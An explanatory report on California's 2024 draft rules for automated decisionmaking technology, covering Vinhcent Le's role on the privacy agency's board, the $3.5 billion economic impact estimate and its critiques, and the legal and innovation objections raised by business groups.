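# Vinhcent Le and the business opposition to California's automated decisionmaking rules

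## The agency, the draft rules and Vinhcent Le's part in them

The California Privacy Protection Agency, now also called CalPrivacy, writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law for businesses. In November 2024 it proposed rules for automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal information to make a decision about someone or to help a human make it. Employers use it to sort job applications, and lenders use it to approve or refuse loans. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the proposal. They cited the agency's own estimate that the whole package of rules would cost $3.5 billion, warned that the rules would harm innovation, and argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, defended opening the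 formal process but conceded that the draft was too broad. In July 2025 the board adopted a much narrower text.

### What Proposition 24 created

The CCPA, which took effect in 2020, let Californians find out what personal information a business had collected about them, make the business delete it, and stop its sale. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, a ballot measure that amended the act. It added rights to correct personal information, to opt out of its sharing, and to limit the use of sensitive information, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). It also created the agency, which in 2022 took over the power to write the CCPA's rules from the state attorney general.

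A five-member board governs the agency and appoints its executive director. The governor picked two members of the first board, including the chair, the Berkeley law professor Jennifer Urban, according to the California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021). The attorney general, the leader of the state Senate and the speaker of the Assembly picked one each. Alastair Mactaggart, whom the agency's *About CalPrivacy* identifies as the author of Proposition 24, joined the board later.

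The law covers ADMT only briefly. It tells the agency to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for ADMT, including profiling, according to *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023). The access right lets people learn how a business used the technology on them, and the opt-out right lets them tell the business not to use it. The law doesn't define ADMT, as the National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* points out, so the agency had to decide which software and which uses the two rights would cover. In a 2023 version, the agency proposed to cover systems that facilitated human decisions even "in part", but it had already narrowed that scope by the 2024 draft.

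### What counted as ADMT

The ADMT article was one part of a package that also covered yearly cybersecurity audits, risk assessments (written comparisons of the benefits and privacy risks of a given use of personal information), updates to existing CCPA rules, and the law's application to insurance companies. The ADMT article takes up 18 of the 142 pages in the agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024).

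ADMT meant any technology that processed personal information and used computation to execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or "substantially facilitate" it. Software substantially facilitated a decision if a human used its output as a key factor, such as a score that a reviewer treated as a primary reason for the decision. A system could therefore fall under the rules even if a person made the final choice. The definition did not specify how heavily a factor had to weigh to be "key".

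Firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets did not count as ADMT, as long as nobody used them to do any of those three things. The agency gave two spreadsheet examples. A business is using ADMT if it runs a regression on its best managers' personal information to find what they have in common, then looks for the same characteristics among junior employees to decide whom to promote, because the calculation replaces human judgment. A manager who enters the performance scores that colleagues have given each junior employee and uses the spreadsheet to calculate a final score is not using ADMT, because humans made the evaluations and the spreadsheet merely organizes them.

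### The three triggers

Using ADMT did not by itself bring a business under the article. The duties began with one of three uses.

The first was a significant decision, meaning one that gave or denied a person a loan or other financial service, housing, insurance, a place in education, a job or contract, healthcare, or essential goods such as groceries and fuel. Some criminal justice matters, such as posting bail bonds, also counted. In employment, the draft covered the use of software to assign shifts, set pay or bonuses, and choose people for promotion, suspension or dismissal, as well as for hiring. It excluded decisions based on certain kinds of information that the CCPA already exempts.

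"Extensive profiling" was the second trigger, and it applied whether or not any decision followed. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their performance at work, health, interests or movements. It counted as extensive when a business systematically observed applicants, students, employees or contractors, systematically observed a publicly accessible place such as a store or a park, or profiled people for behavioral advertising. The agency defined behavioral advertising to include ads based on what a person did within a business's own websites and apps, as well as ads based on tracking across companies. The rules would have covered a store that built a profile from a customer's visits to its own site and used it to choose ads. They generally would not have covered advertising that used no such profile and did not change what the customer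 saw later.

The third way a business came under the article was by using consumers' personal information to train ADMT capable of making significant decisions, establishing a person's identity, identifying or profiling people by their bodies or voices, or generating deepfakes. Because the test was capability, a company that trained a model able to score loan applicants would have had duties to the people in the training data even if no lender had yet used the model.

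### Notice, opt-out and access

Before using ADMT in any of these ways, a business had to give people a prominent notice in plain language. The notice had to state the specific purpose (a phrase like "to improve our services" was not specific enough) and explain the rights to opt out and to get access. It also had to describe the system's logic, the key parameters behind its output, and what part any human would play. For training, the business could leave out how the system worked, but it had to name the uses the system was capable of and the kinds of personal information that would go into it.

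People could then opt out. If someone did so before the processing began, the business could not start it. If the request came later, the business had to stop within 15 business days. It could not keep or use the personal information the system had already processed, and it had to pass the request on to service providers and others it had shared the information with. It had to wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

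The draft's opt-out requirement had wide exceptions. A business did not have to offer an opt-out if it needed the system for security, fraud prevention or physical safety and used it for nothing else. For any significant decision, it could instead offer an appeal to a qualified human with authority to overturn the result. Further exceptions covered hiring, admissions, the assignment of work and pay, and profiling at work or in education, if the business had checked that the system worked as intended and did not discriminate. None of these exceptions applied to behavioral advertising or to training, so under the draft people had a stronger right to opt out of targeted ads than of an algorithm that screened them for a job.

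The right of access covered significant decisions and extensive profiling, but not training. If a person asked, a business had to tell them why it had used the system on them, what output the system had produced about them, how the business had used that output, and how the logic and key parameters had applied to them. If it had used the system on the same person more than four times in a year, it could answer with a summary.

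A business that used facial expressions, voices or other bodily characteristics for significant decisions or extensive profiling also had to check the technology for accuracy and discrimination. The agency gave the example of software that judges the emotions of customer service staff on calls. A business using ADMT for a significant decision or for extensive profiling also had to carry out a risk assessment. That requirement was in a separate article of the package, so the cost of the ADMT article differs from the cost of the whole package.

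### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer large enough to fall under the CCPA receives 2,000 applications for a warehouse job. Its screening software scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter relies mainly on the scores to choose whom to interview. One applicant scores 41 and gets a rejection by email.

The software is ADMT under the draft, even though a recruiter made the decision, because the score was a key factor. Since hiring is also a significant decision, the retailer had to notify the applicant before the software processed her application and explain that it would produce a score, which parameters would affect the score, and how the recruiter would use it.

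Whether she could have refused the screening depends on which of three options the retailer chose. It could let her opt out, and then it would have to assess her application without the software. It could deny her the opt-out but let her appeal to a human reviewer, who would have to consider any relevant information she supplied and could reverse the rejection. Or it could rely on the hiring exception, which gave her neither an opt-out nor an appeal. To use that exception, the retailer had to need the software to judge her ability to do the job, and could use it for nothing else. It also had to evaluate the software, or review the supplier's own evaluation, and adopt policies and training to guard against error and discrimination. The notice had to tell her which exception the retailer was using.

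After the rejection, the applicant could ask for her score, the reasons behind it and the part it had played in the decision. But the business did not have to remind her of this right. The draft required another notice within 15 business days of certain adverse decisions, including refusing someone a loan or a home, cutting their pay or dismissing them, but not rejecting a job applicant. The draft also did not guarantee that a person would look at her application again, or give her any claim to the job.

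### Vinhcent Le

Le was on the board from the start. Anthony Rendon, then speaker of the Assembly, appointed him in March 2021, when Le was a lawyer at the Greenlining Institute, a California nonprofit that works on racial and economic inequality. He worked there on consumer privacy, internet access and algorithmic bias, the tendency of some automated systems to treat groups unequally. According to the California Attorney General, his work helped secure broadband funding and create a program that gave laptops to low-income students. Earlier, he had clerked in a public defender's office.

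Le sat on the board subcommittee that drafted the new rules. The news site CalMatters described him as the member who "led the AI rules drafting process" in an article that LAist ran as *California regulator weakens AI rules*. Staff wrote drafts and the full board voted on them, so the text was not his alone, but no other member was as closely connected with it.

Le left before the board settled the final text. The agency's transcript (2025) of its meeting on January 27, 2025 still lists him as a member. By March 6, Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, had succeeded him. In the agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), Urban welcomes her as the Assembly's appointee "taking over for Vinhcent Le". Robert Rivas, by then the speaker, appointed her, according to *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*, an announcement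 from CITRIS, the research institute where she worked.

The only account of how Le's service ended comes from an interested party, the supporters of the draft rules. In an open letter of April 15, 2025, published by TechEquity (2025), 28 unions and advocacy groups wrote that he had been "unceremoniously removed" in January. If the month is right, he was removed in its last days. The signatories listed the removal among the forms of pressure on the agency, but they did not say who made the decision, give a reason or offer evidence that business groups were involved. Le later became vice president for AI policy at TechEquity, a California group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality. Urban gave no reason for his departure when she introduced Nonnecke. It is fair to conclude that Rivas chose the successor. It is not established whether he also dismissed Le, or why Le was removed,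 and the board's decision to weaken the rules a few months later does not settle either question.

### Timeline

The agency first asked for preliminary comments in February 2023 and held three public sessions on its drafts in May 2024. The main dates after the drafts reached the board are these:

- **March 8, 2024:** The board voted 3–2 to move the draft rules on ADMT and risk assessments toward formal rulemaking, the legal process in which the agency must publish its proposal, take and answer public comments, and justify the final text. Lydia de la Torre, a founding member, opposed advancing the ADMT part and later resigned, as the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues* recounts.
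- **November 8, 2024:** The board voted to begin formal rulemaking on the whole package.
- **November 22, 2024:** The agency published the draft and opened the comment period, with a deadline of January 14, 2025.
- **January 13, 2025:** One day before that deadline, the agency extended the period and added a hearing on February 19, which became the new closing date.
- **July 24, 2025:** After a further round of comments on a narrower text, the board adopted the final rules by 5–0, the tally that EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, reported. They took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*.

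## How the agency reached $3.5 billion, and why business economists disputed it

California agencies must prepare an economic analysis, called a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, for any proposed rule whose costs and benefits together will exceed $50 million in a year. The state Department of Finance reviews the analysis and sends comments, in what the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* (2024) calls an iterative process. Economists at the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and at California State University, Sacramento, wrote the assessment for the privacy package. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, 2027. The ADMT rules made up about a quarter of that:

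| Part of the package | First-year cost | Share of total | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.05 billion | 59% | $308–615 million |
| ADMT rules | $835 million | 24% | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $369 million | 11% | None estimated |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | 6% | $31–62 million |

Audits are the largest estimated cost because each of 25,167 companies would need 750 to 1,250 hours of work, at $75 to $290 an hour. The insurance provisions added no cost because the economists judged that they only restated existing duties.

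Costs drop steeply after 2027. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each year of continued compliance with the audit, ADMT and risk assessment rules would cost 15% to 30% as much as complying for the first time. The package averages about $1.0 billion a year over ten years. Quoting $3.5 billion as a yearly cost, or as the cost of the ADMT rules, misreads the estimate.

### The baseline

The figures cover only the cost of work beyond what existing law already required, not a business's total spending on privacy law. Behnke and colleagues used existing law as their baseline and assumed that every business was fully complying with it.

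This greatly reduced the estimated cost of risk assessments. A complete assessment typically takes several employees months. But the economists reasoned that federal and state bans on unfair business practices already require a company to weigh the benefits and harms of how it uses people's data, so only organizing and recording the information was new. They estimated that this would take 120 hours and cost each business $6,768. The draft would also have barred businesses from processing personal information if the privacy risks outweighed the benefits. The economists counted no lost revenue from this ban because they considered such processing already illegal.

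The baseline for ADMT included systems that businesses had built for other CCPA rights. For example, a company that sells personal information must already let people opt out of the sale, so the estimate covers only the work of extending its opt-out system to ADMT.

### The $835 million for ADMT

Behnke and colleagues made a single cost estimate for the notices, opt-outs, access requests and testing. They assumed that a business would need about a quarter of a year to comply, with 4 to 6 hours of work a day for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours in total. At $91.14 an hour, the state's estimate of a software developer's wage in early 2023, the work would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810.

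They then needed to know how many businesses the rules would affect. They estimated that the CCPA covered 52,326 businesses with a physical presence in California, but they had no data on how many of these used ADMT in a way that would trigger the rules. They therefore tried three proportions, using the midpoint of 300 hours, or $27,342 per business:

| Share of covered businesses using ADMT | Number of businesses | First-year cost |
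|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1.43 billion |
| Average of the three | | $835 million |

By taking the average, the economists in effect assumed that 58% of covered businesses use ADMT in these ways, and they offered no evidence for that proportion over 30% or 80%. Their range also leaves out the uncertainty about hours. The cost would be $286 million with 240 hours and a quarter of the businesses, and $1.7 billion with 360 hours and all of them. They used the same three proportions for risk assessments, so choosing the lowest or the highest for both would have made the headline figure $2.9 billion or $4.2 billion.

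The economists used their judgment to estimate the hours. They consulted people in the industry about audits and risk assessments, but for ADMT they relied on their "own understanding" of what was new in the rules and how it compared with the other estimates. They also assigned every business the same 300 hours, regardless of how many screening tools it ran.

The number of businesses is probably too high. About 24,700 qualified because their revenue exceeded roughly $28 million. The other 27,659 were smaller firms, nearly all in industries where a company could plausibly buy, sell or share data on 100,000 people or households a year. The economists assumed that they all did, and acknowledged that this was probably a substantial overstatement. If firms with fewer than five employees never handled that much data, the group would shrink from about 27,000 to 5,541, and the same calculation would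 put the ADMT estimate at roughly $490 million.

Other choices lowered the estimate. Behnke and colleagues read the law as requiring them to assess only California businesses, so they left out companies with no physical presence in the state, although the rules would bind many of them. They also counted the developer's wage but not the cost of benefits.

### Benefits in dollars, but none for ADMT

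Behnke and colleagues weighed these costs against estimated benefits of $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036, all from reduced cybercrime. They started with the losses Californians reported to the FBI for seven kinds of crime, including data breaches, ransomware and business email compromise, in which criminals use a hijacked work account to have money sent to them. They projected those losses forward to $105.2 billion in 2036, then multiplied by five because the FBI had found that only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, reported the attack. They then assumed that audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6% of the losses.

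The economists averaged their three proportions of businesses to estimate the cost of risk assessments, but they assumed that all 52,326 businesses would reduce their losses when they estimated the benefits. If they had counted only the businesses that had to carry out audits, the benefit in 2027 would have been $734 million.

The ADMT rules, which had $835 million in first-year costs, contributed nothing to these sums. Behnke and colleagues expected the rules to reduce discrimination in hiring, give people more control over their information and let them avoid prices tailored to their profiles, but found no data to put a dollar value on these benefits. The benefits could still be large, since the economists believed they could not measure the "vast majority" of the whole package's benefits, but the assessment cannot show whether the ADMT rules were worth their cost.

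### Jobs, investment and tax revenue

The economists fed the costs and benefits into a model of the state economy. It projected that in 2027 investment would be $31 billion lower, and employment 98,000 jobs lower, than they would otherwise have been. The job shortfall would peak at 126,000 in 2030 before becoming a gain of 241,000 in 2036. These figures are measured against a growing economy and do not represent layoffs, and the early losses are less than half of one percent of the state's jobs. The model treated the package as a whole, so it gives no separate figure for jobs lost to the ADMT rules. The later recovery depends on the savings from reduced cybercrime.

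The California Department of Finance (2024) wrote in September that it "generally concurs" with the method, but it questioned these modelled effects. It asked the economists to explain why they had described the initial fall in investment as small when it was 5.5% of all investment in the state, and why they had then projected a rise of nearly 36% by 2036, even in industries that the rules did not directly affect. It also found that their percentages for tax revenue implied a total state revenue of about $2 trillion, whereas a $6 billion gain would be 2% to 3% of the actual total. It asked for job effects by industry, since the information and professional services industries would bear much of the impact. Finance did not challenge the ADMT estimate, the number of businesses or the cybercrime projection.

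Published accounts of the assessment differ on tax revenue. Finance cites a loss of $2.7 billion in the first year and a gain of $6.1 billion by 2036. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, cite a loss that peaks at $2.8 billion in 2028 and a gain of $4.3 billion in 2036. The California Privacy Protection Agency also had a version dated October 2024, which may explain the gap, although Genest and Williams say they reviewed the August one. In its statement on the final, narrower rules in 2025, the agency estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 and a gain of 358,000 in 2037.

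### The Capitol Matrix critique

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) asked Michael Genest and Brad Williams of Capitol Matrix Consulting to review the assessment. They concluded that the rules were likely to cause a substantial net loss to businesses, consumers and governments. CalChamber presented their report in *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) on November 8, the day the board voted to begin formal rulemaking. In February, CalChamber (2025) cited the report as evidence that the agency had "drastically underestimated" the cost to businesses.

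Their most damaging criticism, that the assessment miscalculated growth rates, is correct. To project cybercrime losses, Behnke and colleagues divided the total percentage increase from 2016 to 2023 by eight and treated the result as a compound annual growth rate. Losses from business email compromise rose by 358% over that period, which gave them a rate of 44.77%. Compounded over the seven years from 2016 to 2023, that rate would have multiplied losses by 13, but losses actually grew to about 4.6 times their starting level. The correct rate is 24.29%. For data breaches, the assessment used 66.11%, but the correct rate is 30.04%.

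With the corrected rates, Genest and Williams put the 2036 losses at $9.2 billion, down from the original $105.2 billion. They calculated that the rules would then save $6.7 billion that year if the other assumptions held, but their loss figure implies savings of $5.8 billion. Either way, about nine-tenths of the projected benefit disappears, and presumably so does much of the modelled recovery in jobs and investment.

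Even so, $5.8 billion is more than ten times what the package would cost businesses in 2036. Correcting the growth rate does not by itself produce a net loss, so Genest and Williams also needed their other objections to the savings. They pointed out that ransomware made up only 1% of the reported losses in 2023, so its reporting rate was a poor guide to the rest. They also noted that multiplying the projected losses by five brought them to $523 billion a year, about the size of California's business and professional services sector. Businesses would surely act long before losses grew that large, even without new rules.

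The 12.6% figure is even weaker. Behnke and colleagues took it from an IBM survey in which data breaches cost more at organizations with a high level of noncompliance with existing rules. Genest and Williams objected that adding new rules does not make companies obey the old ones. The figure also conflicts with the assessment's baseline, which assumes that businesses already comply with existing law.

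Genest and Williams overstated the academic evidence. They found that only two of the 59 works in the assessment's bibliography tested whether anything like the proposed rules reduces successful attacks, and they said that both contradicted the assessment. By their own description, one study did not measure the quality of audits, and the other found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks. This leaves the 12.6% figure without good support, but it does not show that audits are ineffective.

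All of these criticisms concern audits and risk assessments. The economists had claimed no savings from the ADMT rules, so correcting the savings does not change the ADMT estimate.

### The objections that do affect ADMT

Genest and Williams argued that the hourly pay rates left out payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions and overtime, which add 30% or more to wages. Adding 30% would raise the ADMT estimate from $835 million to about $1.09 billion. Behnke and colleagues had made a similar adjustment when they estimated the agency's own costs, multiplying staff salaries by 1.75 to cover benefits, equipment and other expenses. Genest and Williams argued that the cost of the whole package was understated by more than $1 billion, but they also raised outside auditors' fees by 30%, and the assessment's rate for mid-sized companies already allowed for an audit firm's downtime and profit. If auditors'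 fees are left unchanged, the increase is about $720 million.

Genest and Williams also argued that including out-of-state companies could add several billion dollars. Behnke and colleagues had deliberately excluded those companies as outside the scope of the analysis. Genest and Williams replied that the exclusion leaves out effects within California, because companies might leave the market and consumers would then face less choice and higher prices. The amount is plausible, since another 30,000 businesses would add about $2 billion at the assessment's average of about $66,000 per covered business. But Genest and Williams gave the number of companies only as "tens of thousands" and did not show how they reached their total.

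Genest and Williams were half right about continuing costs. They wrote that the ADMT estimate covered the initial programming but not later expenses, such as running a manual process for people who opt out, answering requests for information and losing income from targeted advertising. The assessment does include $125 million to $250 million a year for ADMT after 2027, but Behnke and colleagues set that amount as a percentage of the first-year cost and did not estimate any of those expenses separately. The manual process might cost less than Genest and Williams feared because many employers and lenders could use an exception to the opt-out, though advertisers could not.

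The economists knew little about how many businesses relied on targeted advertising. They checked 100 websites of covered businesses by hand and found no advertisements, which they attributed to the small sample. They eventually assumed that dropping behavioral advertising from the ADMT rules would exempt a fifth of the businesses and so cut the compliance cost by a fifth. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* rejected this option and the other less stringent alternatives, saying they would be less effective.

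Genest and Williams also said that the assessment failed to meet a state requirement to address incentives for innovation. It has a one-paragraph section on the subject, which suggests that companies will innovate to make up for business they lose to the restrictions. Elsewhere Behnke and colleagues admit that they had no data to predict changes in innovation or productivity. Genest and Williams took a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise global output by 7%, calculated that a similar rise in California would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036, and argued that stifling even a small fraction of ADMT use would cost tens of billions. They did not estimate how much use the rules would prevent, and the forecast covers all generative AI, much of which would never trigger the rules.

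The agency evidently did not adopt the main corrections. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, still counts 52,326 affected businesses and projects benefits of $111 billion in 2037, far more than the corrected growth rates could produce. The agency also repeated that regulation can be expected to encourage innovation. It wrote that the main difficulty in comparing costs with benefits was that the benefits it could not quantify were much more significant than the costs.

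## Objections about legal authority and innovation, and the answers to them

The business groups also argued that the agency had no power to make most of these rules, so a lower cost estimate would not have satisfied them. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent on February 18, contains the fullest version of this argument. Most of the replies came from the agency's board, which had debated the same points on November 8, 2024, before voting to begin formal rulemaking.

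### What the law lets the agency regulate

The dispute over authority is about a sentence of the CCPA that calls for rules on access and opt-out rights for ADMT, "including profiling", and for meaningful information about the logic involved when a business answers an access request. CalChamber read this as permission only to clarify how existing privacy rights apply to ADMT. In its view, requiring businesses to test software for bias and document how a model works was AI regulation, and Proposition 24 never mentions artificial intelligence. It also objected to requiring businesses to give notice before using ADMT, because the sentence covers only responses to people who ask.

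CalChamber added that the legislature had already declined to impose some of these duties. A 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for ADMT used in important decisions, and a 2022 bill, AB 1651, would have given employees rights over its use at work. Both failed. Members of the California Legislature also raised concerns in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter sent to the board after Nonnecke had replaced Le. But a bill's failure is weak evidence of what an earlier law allows, and voters had given the agency its power over ADMT in 2020.

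Urban answered in November that the board had no choice about the subject. According to the CPPA's transcript, she said that the law required rules on ADMT opt-outs and that someone had already sued the agency for writing its rules too late. She did not name the plaintiff, but the board's agenda that day included a case that CalChamber had brought against the agency. Drew Liebert, a board member who had worked at the legislature for 20 years, doubted that lawmakers would do better. He said they see thousands of bills a year and cannot spend as much time on behavioral advertising as the board was spending. These answers explain why the agency had to write some ADMT rules, but not why it had the authority to write rules this broad.

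Several speakers wanted the agency to wait for Governor Gavin Newsom, who had issued an executive order on AI in 2023. Le replied that the order dealt with generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and that the agency's rules did not focus on that technology. He was only partly right, because the ADMT article covered the training of systems that could make deepfakes, and the risk assessment article also covered the training of generative models such as large language models.

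The agency had also cited AB 1008, a 2024 law under which personal information can exist inside an AI system. CalChamber answered that the law clarifies a definition without giving the agency new powers, and that staff had written the draft before the law passed. That seems right, though AB 1008 supports the agency on the narrower point that a company cannot escape the CCPA just because the personal information is inside a model.

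### Whether there is a separate right to opt out

CalChamber's boldest claim was that voters never created a right to opt out of ADMT. It argued that the agency could only explain how the CCPA's other rights apply when a business uses ADMT, namely the rights to opt out of the sale or sharing of information and to limit the use of sensitive information.

This reading makes the sentence nearly redundant, since people could already limit the use of their sensitive information whether or not software was involved. Mactaggart, whom CalChamber repeatedly quoted as the author of Proposition 24, did not argue for this reading in November. He proposed dropping the opt-out wherever a person was "materially involved" in the decision, which implies that the opt-out should exist when nobody is.

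### The word "solely"

Mactaggart's proposal came from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Mactaggart told the board that California's language was "literally lifted" from it and that he had intended the same limit. Urban believed that "solely" had been "explicitly removed from our statute". She added that the European rule was never meant to let a business escape it by pretending a person was involved.

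CalChamber proposed restoring the word "solely", so that the definition would cover only "solely automated technology" whose primary purpose was to make a significant decision. It argued that "automated" means without human control, so a decision that a human can overturn is not automated. It also argued that software that only informs a decision does not make one. It said the agency had conceded the point in its draft by letting businesses offer an appeal to a human.

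The appeal argument is weak, because an appeal comes after the software has rejected someone. The phrase "including profiling" is also a problem for CalChamber, since software can profile a person without making the final decision. The word "solely" gives less protection than CalChamber assumed. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score.

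The agency's draft gave the rejected warehouse applicant, whose recruiter relied mainly on her score of 41, a right to learn how the software had scored her. She would probably have had no ADMT rights under CalChamber's text, because a person made the decision.

CalChamber had a stronger argument about training. The law refers to a business's "use" of ADMT, and training a model on people's information does not involve making decisions about them.

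### Constitutional objections

CalChamber also argued that parts of the package would violate the US Constitution. It relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court found in 2024 that California could not easily force social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because such reports express opinions. CalChamber made the same argument about risk assessments, which require a business to judge whether its own practices harm people, and about notices explaining how a business plans to use a system's output. The comparison is weaker for the notices, because what a system produces and how a business uses it are closer to plain facts. CalChamber acknowledged that courts apply a less demanding test to commercial speech.

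CalChamber's claim that the access right would force companies to reveal trade secrets, contrary to federal law, is harder to defend, since CalChamber itself pointed out that the CCPA already exempts trade secrets. Its complaint about vagueness is stronger. The draft regulated training for any system "capable of" certain uses, and CalChamber noted that even a spreadsheet is capable of making a significant decision.

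### Deliveries, hotel rooms and spreadsheets

The think tank TechFreedom said in *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (Jung, 2025) that the definition of ADMT covered "virtually all software". Mactaggart had made the same complaint in November. He said the rules would let a customer tell Amazon or DoorDash to deliver a package without using its delivery software, or ask a hotel clerk to book a room without the booking system. He also said that a barbershop that took bookings online would need a risk assessment, as would a chain store that used Excel to choose its opening hours.

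Phillip Laird, the agency's general counsel, replied that some of these examples "would actually not be subject to these rules". He did not say which, but the example of opening hours appears to fall outside the draft, because choosing them is not a significant decision about any person. Mactaggart also said that people could opt out of ads matched to the page they were reading, but the definition of behavioral advertising excluded such ads if the business did not use them to build a profile.

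The draft covered the delivery example more clearly than hotels and flights. It defined a significant decision to include one that results in "access to" essential goods, and it listed groceries and medicine among them. It left unclear whether "housing" and "essential goods or services" included hotels and flights. A company could have offered an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out, but Mactaggart thought that unworkable for businesses with so many customers. He wanted to remove "access to" and cover only denials, such as a refused loan. Le agreed about "access to" and said he did not want risk assessments for a reservation on Booking.com.

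### Advertising to existing customers

Mactaggart was right that the draft covered first-party advertising, in which a business uses what it knows about its own customers. The Software and Information Industry Association, which has more than 380 members, gave the example of an online store that reminds a customer who regularly buys dishwasher detergent to reorder it. The California Grocers Association said a family business with four rural stores had saved up for a discount program and feared that customers would opt out without realizing they would lose their coupons.

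Neelofer Shaikh, an agency attorney, answered that the rules did not prohibit such advertising but would give customers a choice, as they have when they unsubscribe from an email list. CalChamber replied in February that the laws on email and telephone marketing regulate how a company contacts people, whereas the draft regulated what information a company could use to choose the message. The opt-out would still have limited the damage the grocers feared, since customers who did nothing would keep their coupons and the draft required a notice explaining the choice. Nobody at the meeting estimated how many people would opt out.

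The legal argument was harder to answer. Proposition 24 expressly addresses advertising, but it gives people a right to opt out only of advertising based on their activity across different businesses or services. Urban pointed out that the law also requires an opt-out for profiling, which it defines broadly enough to include a company's dealings with its own customers. But if the profiling opt-out already covered all personalized advertising, voters would have had little need for a separate, narrower advertising right.

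Le explained that the advertising rule was meant to protect vulnerable people from companies that used what they knew about them to target them with predatory offers, such as loans or for-profit colleges. Behnke and colleagues gave this worry some support in the impact assessment by citing research suggesting that targeted ads tend to promote products from low-quality sellers. Even so, Le said he was "responsive" to the complaint that the rule was not part of the bargain behind the law.

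### Predictions about innovation

Business groups predicted that the rules would slow the development of AI in California. The Software and Information Industry Association said the opt-out from training would "hamstring" startups. TechNet, which represents about 90 technology companies, said the opt-out rules would make it harder to use ADMT to improve efficiency. Biocom California, a life sciences group, warned of delays in matching patients to clinical trials. The California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce feared that large companies would leave the state and that small firms would suffer as a result.

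These groups offered very little evidence of the size of these effects. CalChamber relied on Genest and Williams's figure of tens of billions of dollars a year and added no estimate of its own. Some opponents also misread the official numbers. One comment to the CPPA gave the rules' "direct costs" as $31 billion, but that figure is the modelled fall in investment in 2027.

Opponents argued more specifically that if some groups of people opt out more than others, the remaining training data will represent the population less well, and a model trained on it may be less accurate for those groups. CalChamber cited federal guidance and the EU's AI Act on the need for representative data, and noted that the agency had warned about skewed data. This is plausible, but CalChamber had no evidence about how many people would opt out or how they would differ from everyone else. The argument is also hard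 to reconcile with its claim that preventing bias is not a privacy agency's job.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association raised a related objection about fraud detection, which depends on customer data. The draft's text supports this objection, because its exception for fraud prevention did not apply to training.

The impact assessment did not measure the effect on innovation either. In section 4.5, Behnke and colleagues wrote that regulation "can often be expected to induce innovation", because companies invest to offset new costs or take advantage of new opportunities, but they cited no study and gave no figure. They projected that some business would move to other states but that the affected industries would keep more than 99% of their revenue.

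### Le's case for starting the formal process

Le told the board that, after seeing the cost estimate and hearing from businesses, he expected to have to narrow the draft. He welcomed suggestions to exempt low-risk activities and to phase in the rules for small businesses. He said formal comment was the time to start "redlining these regulations" and get to "a place that isn't $3.5 billion".

Le wanted to keep rights for high-stakes decisions. He gave the example of a job applicant rejected by an applicant tracking system, who could use the right of access to learn that her qualifications had not matched, then reply that her education should count for three years of experience. Le acknowledged that the language "doesn't quite get us there". In one respect he was asking for more than the draft guaranteed, because the hiring exception let an employer refuse both an opt-out and an appeal.

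Mactaggart, who had opposed the drafts at meetings in December, March and July, was not persuaded. He said he had been hearing for a year that the board should advance the rules now and fix them later. "Someone has the pen", he said, and he asked why they shouldn't write narrower rules first. He proposed removing the articles on risk assessments and ADMT and moving ahead with the rest of the package. He also feared a headline that the agency was imposing about $2 billion in costs through those two articles alone. That figure is close to the assessment's highest scenario, about $1.8 billion, but its main estimates for the two articles total about $1.04 billion.

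Le said the text had not changed since March because the subcommittee had received conflicting advice. "Do you listen to Consumer Reports or do you listen to the business chamber?" he asked. The drafters had kept a "very consumer friendly" version until everyone could comment. He was already hearing more support for the rules on healthcare, housing and employment than for those on behavioral advertising or training.

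There was also a procedural reason to wait. Le asked what would happen if the board dropped behavioral advertising that day. Laird said the economists would have to revise the impact assessment, which had taken them about eight months to prepare, and the Department of Finance would need another 60 to 90 days to review it. Once formal rulemaking had begun, the board could make the same change by updating only a five-page form. Mactaggart doubted that removing requirements from an existing model would take so long. Laird had said that dropping a single requirement might be easier, so the delay was a stronger argument against a general rewrite than against the single change Le had asked about.

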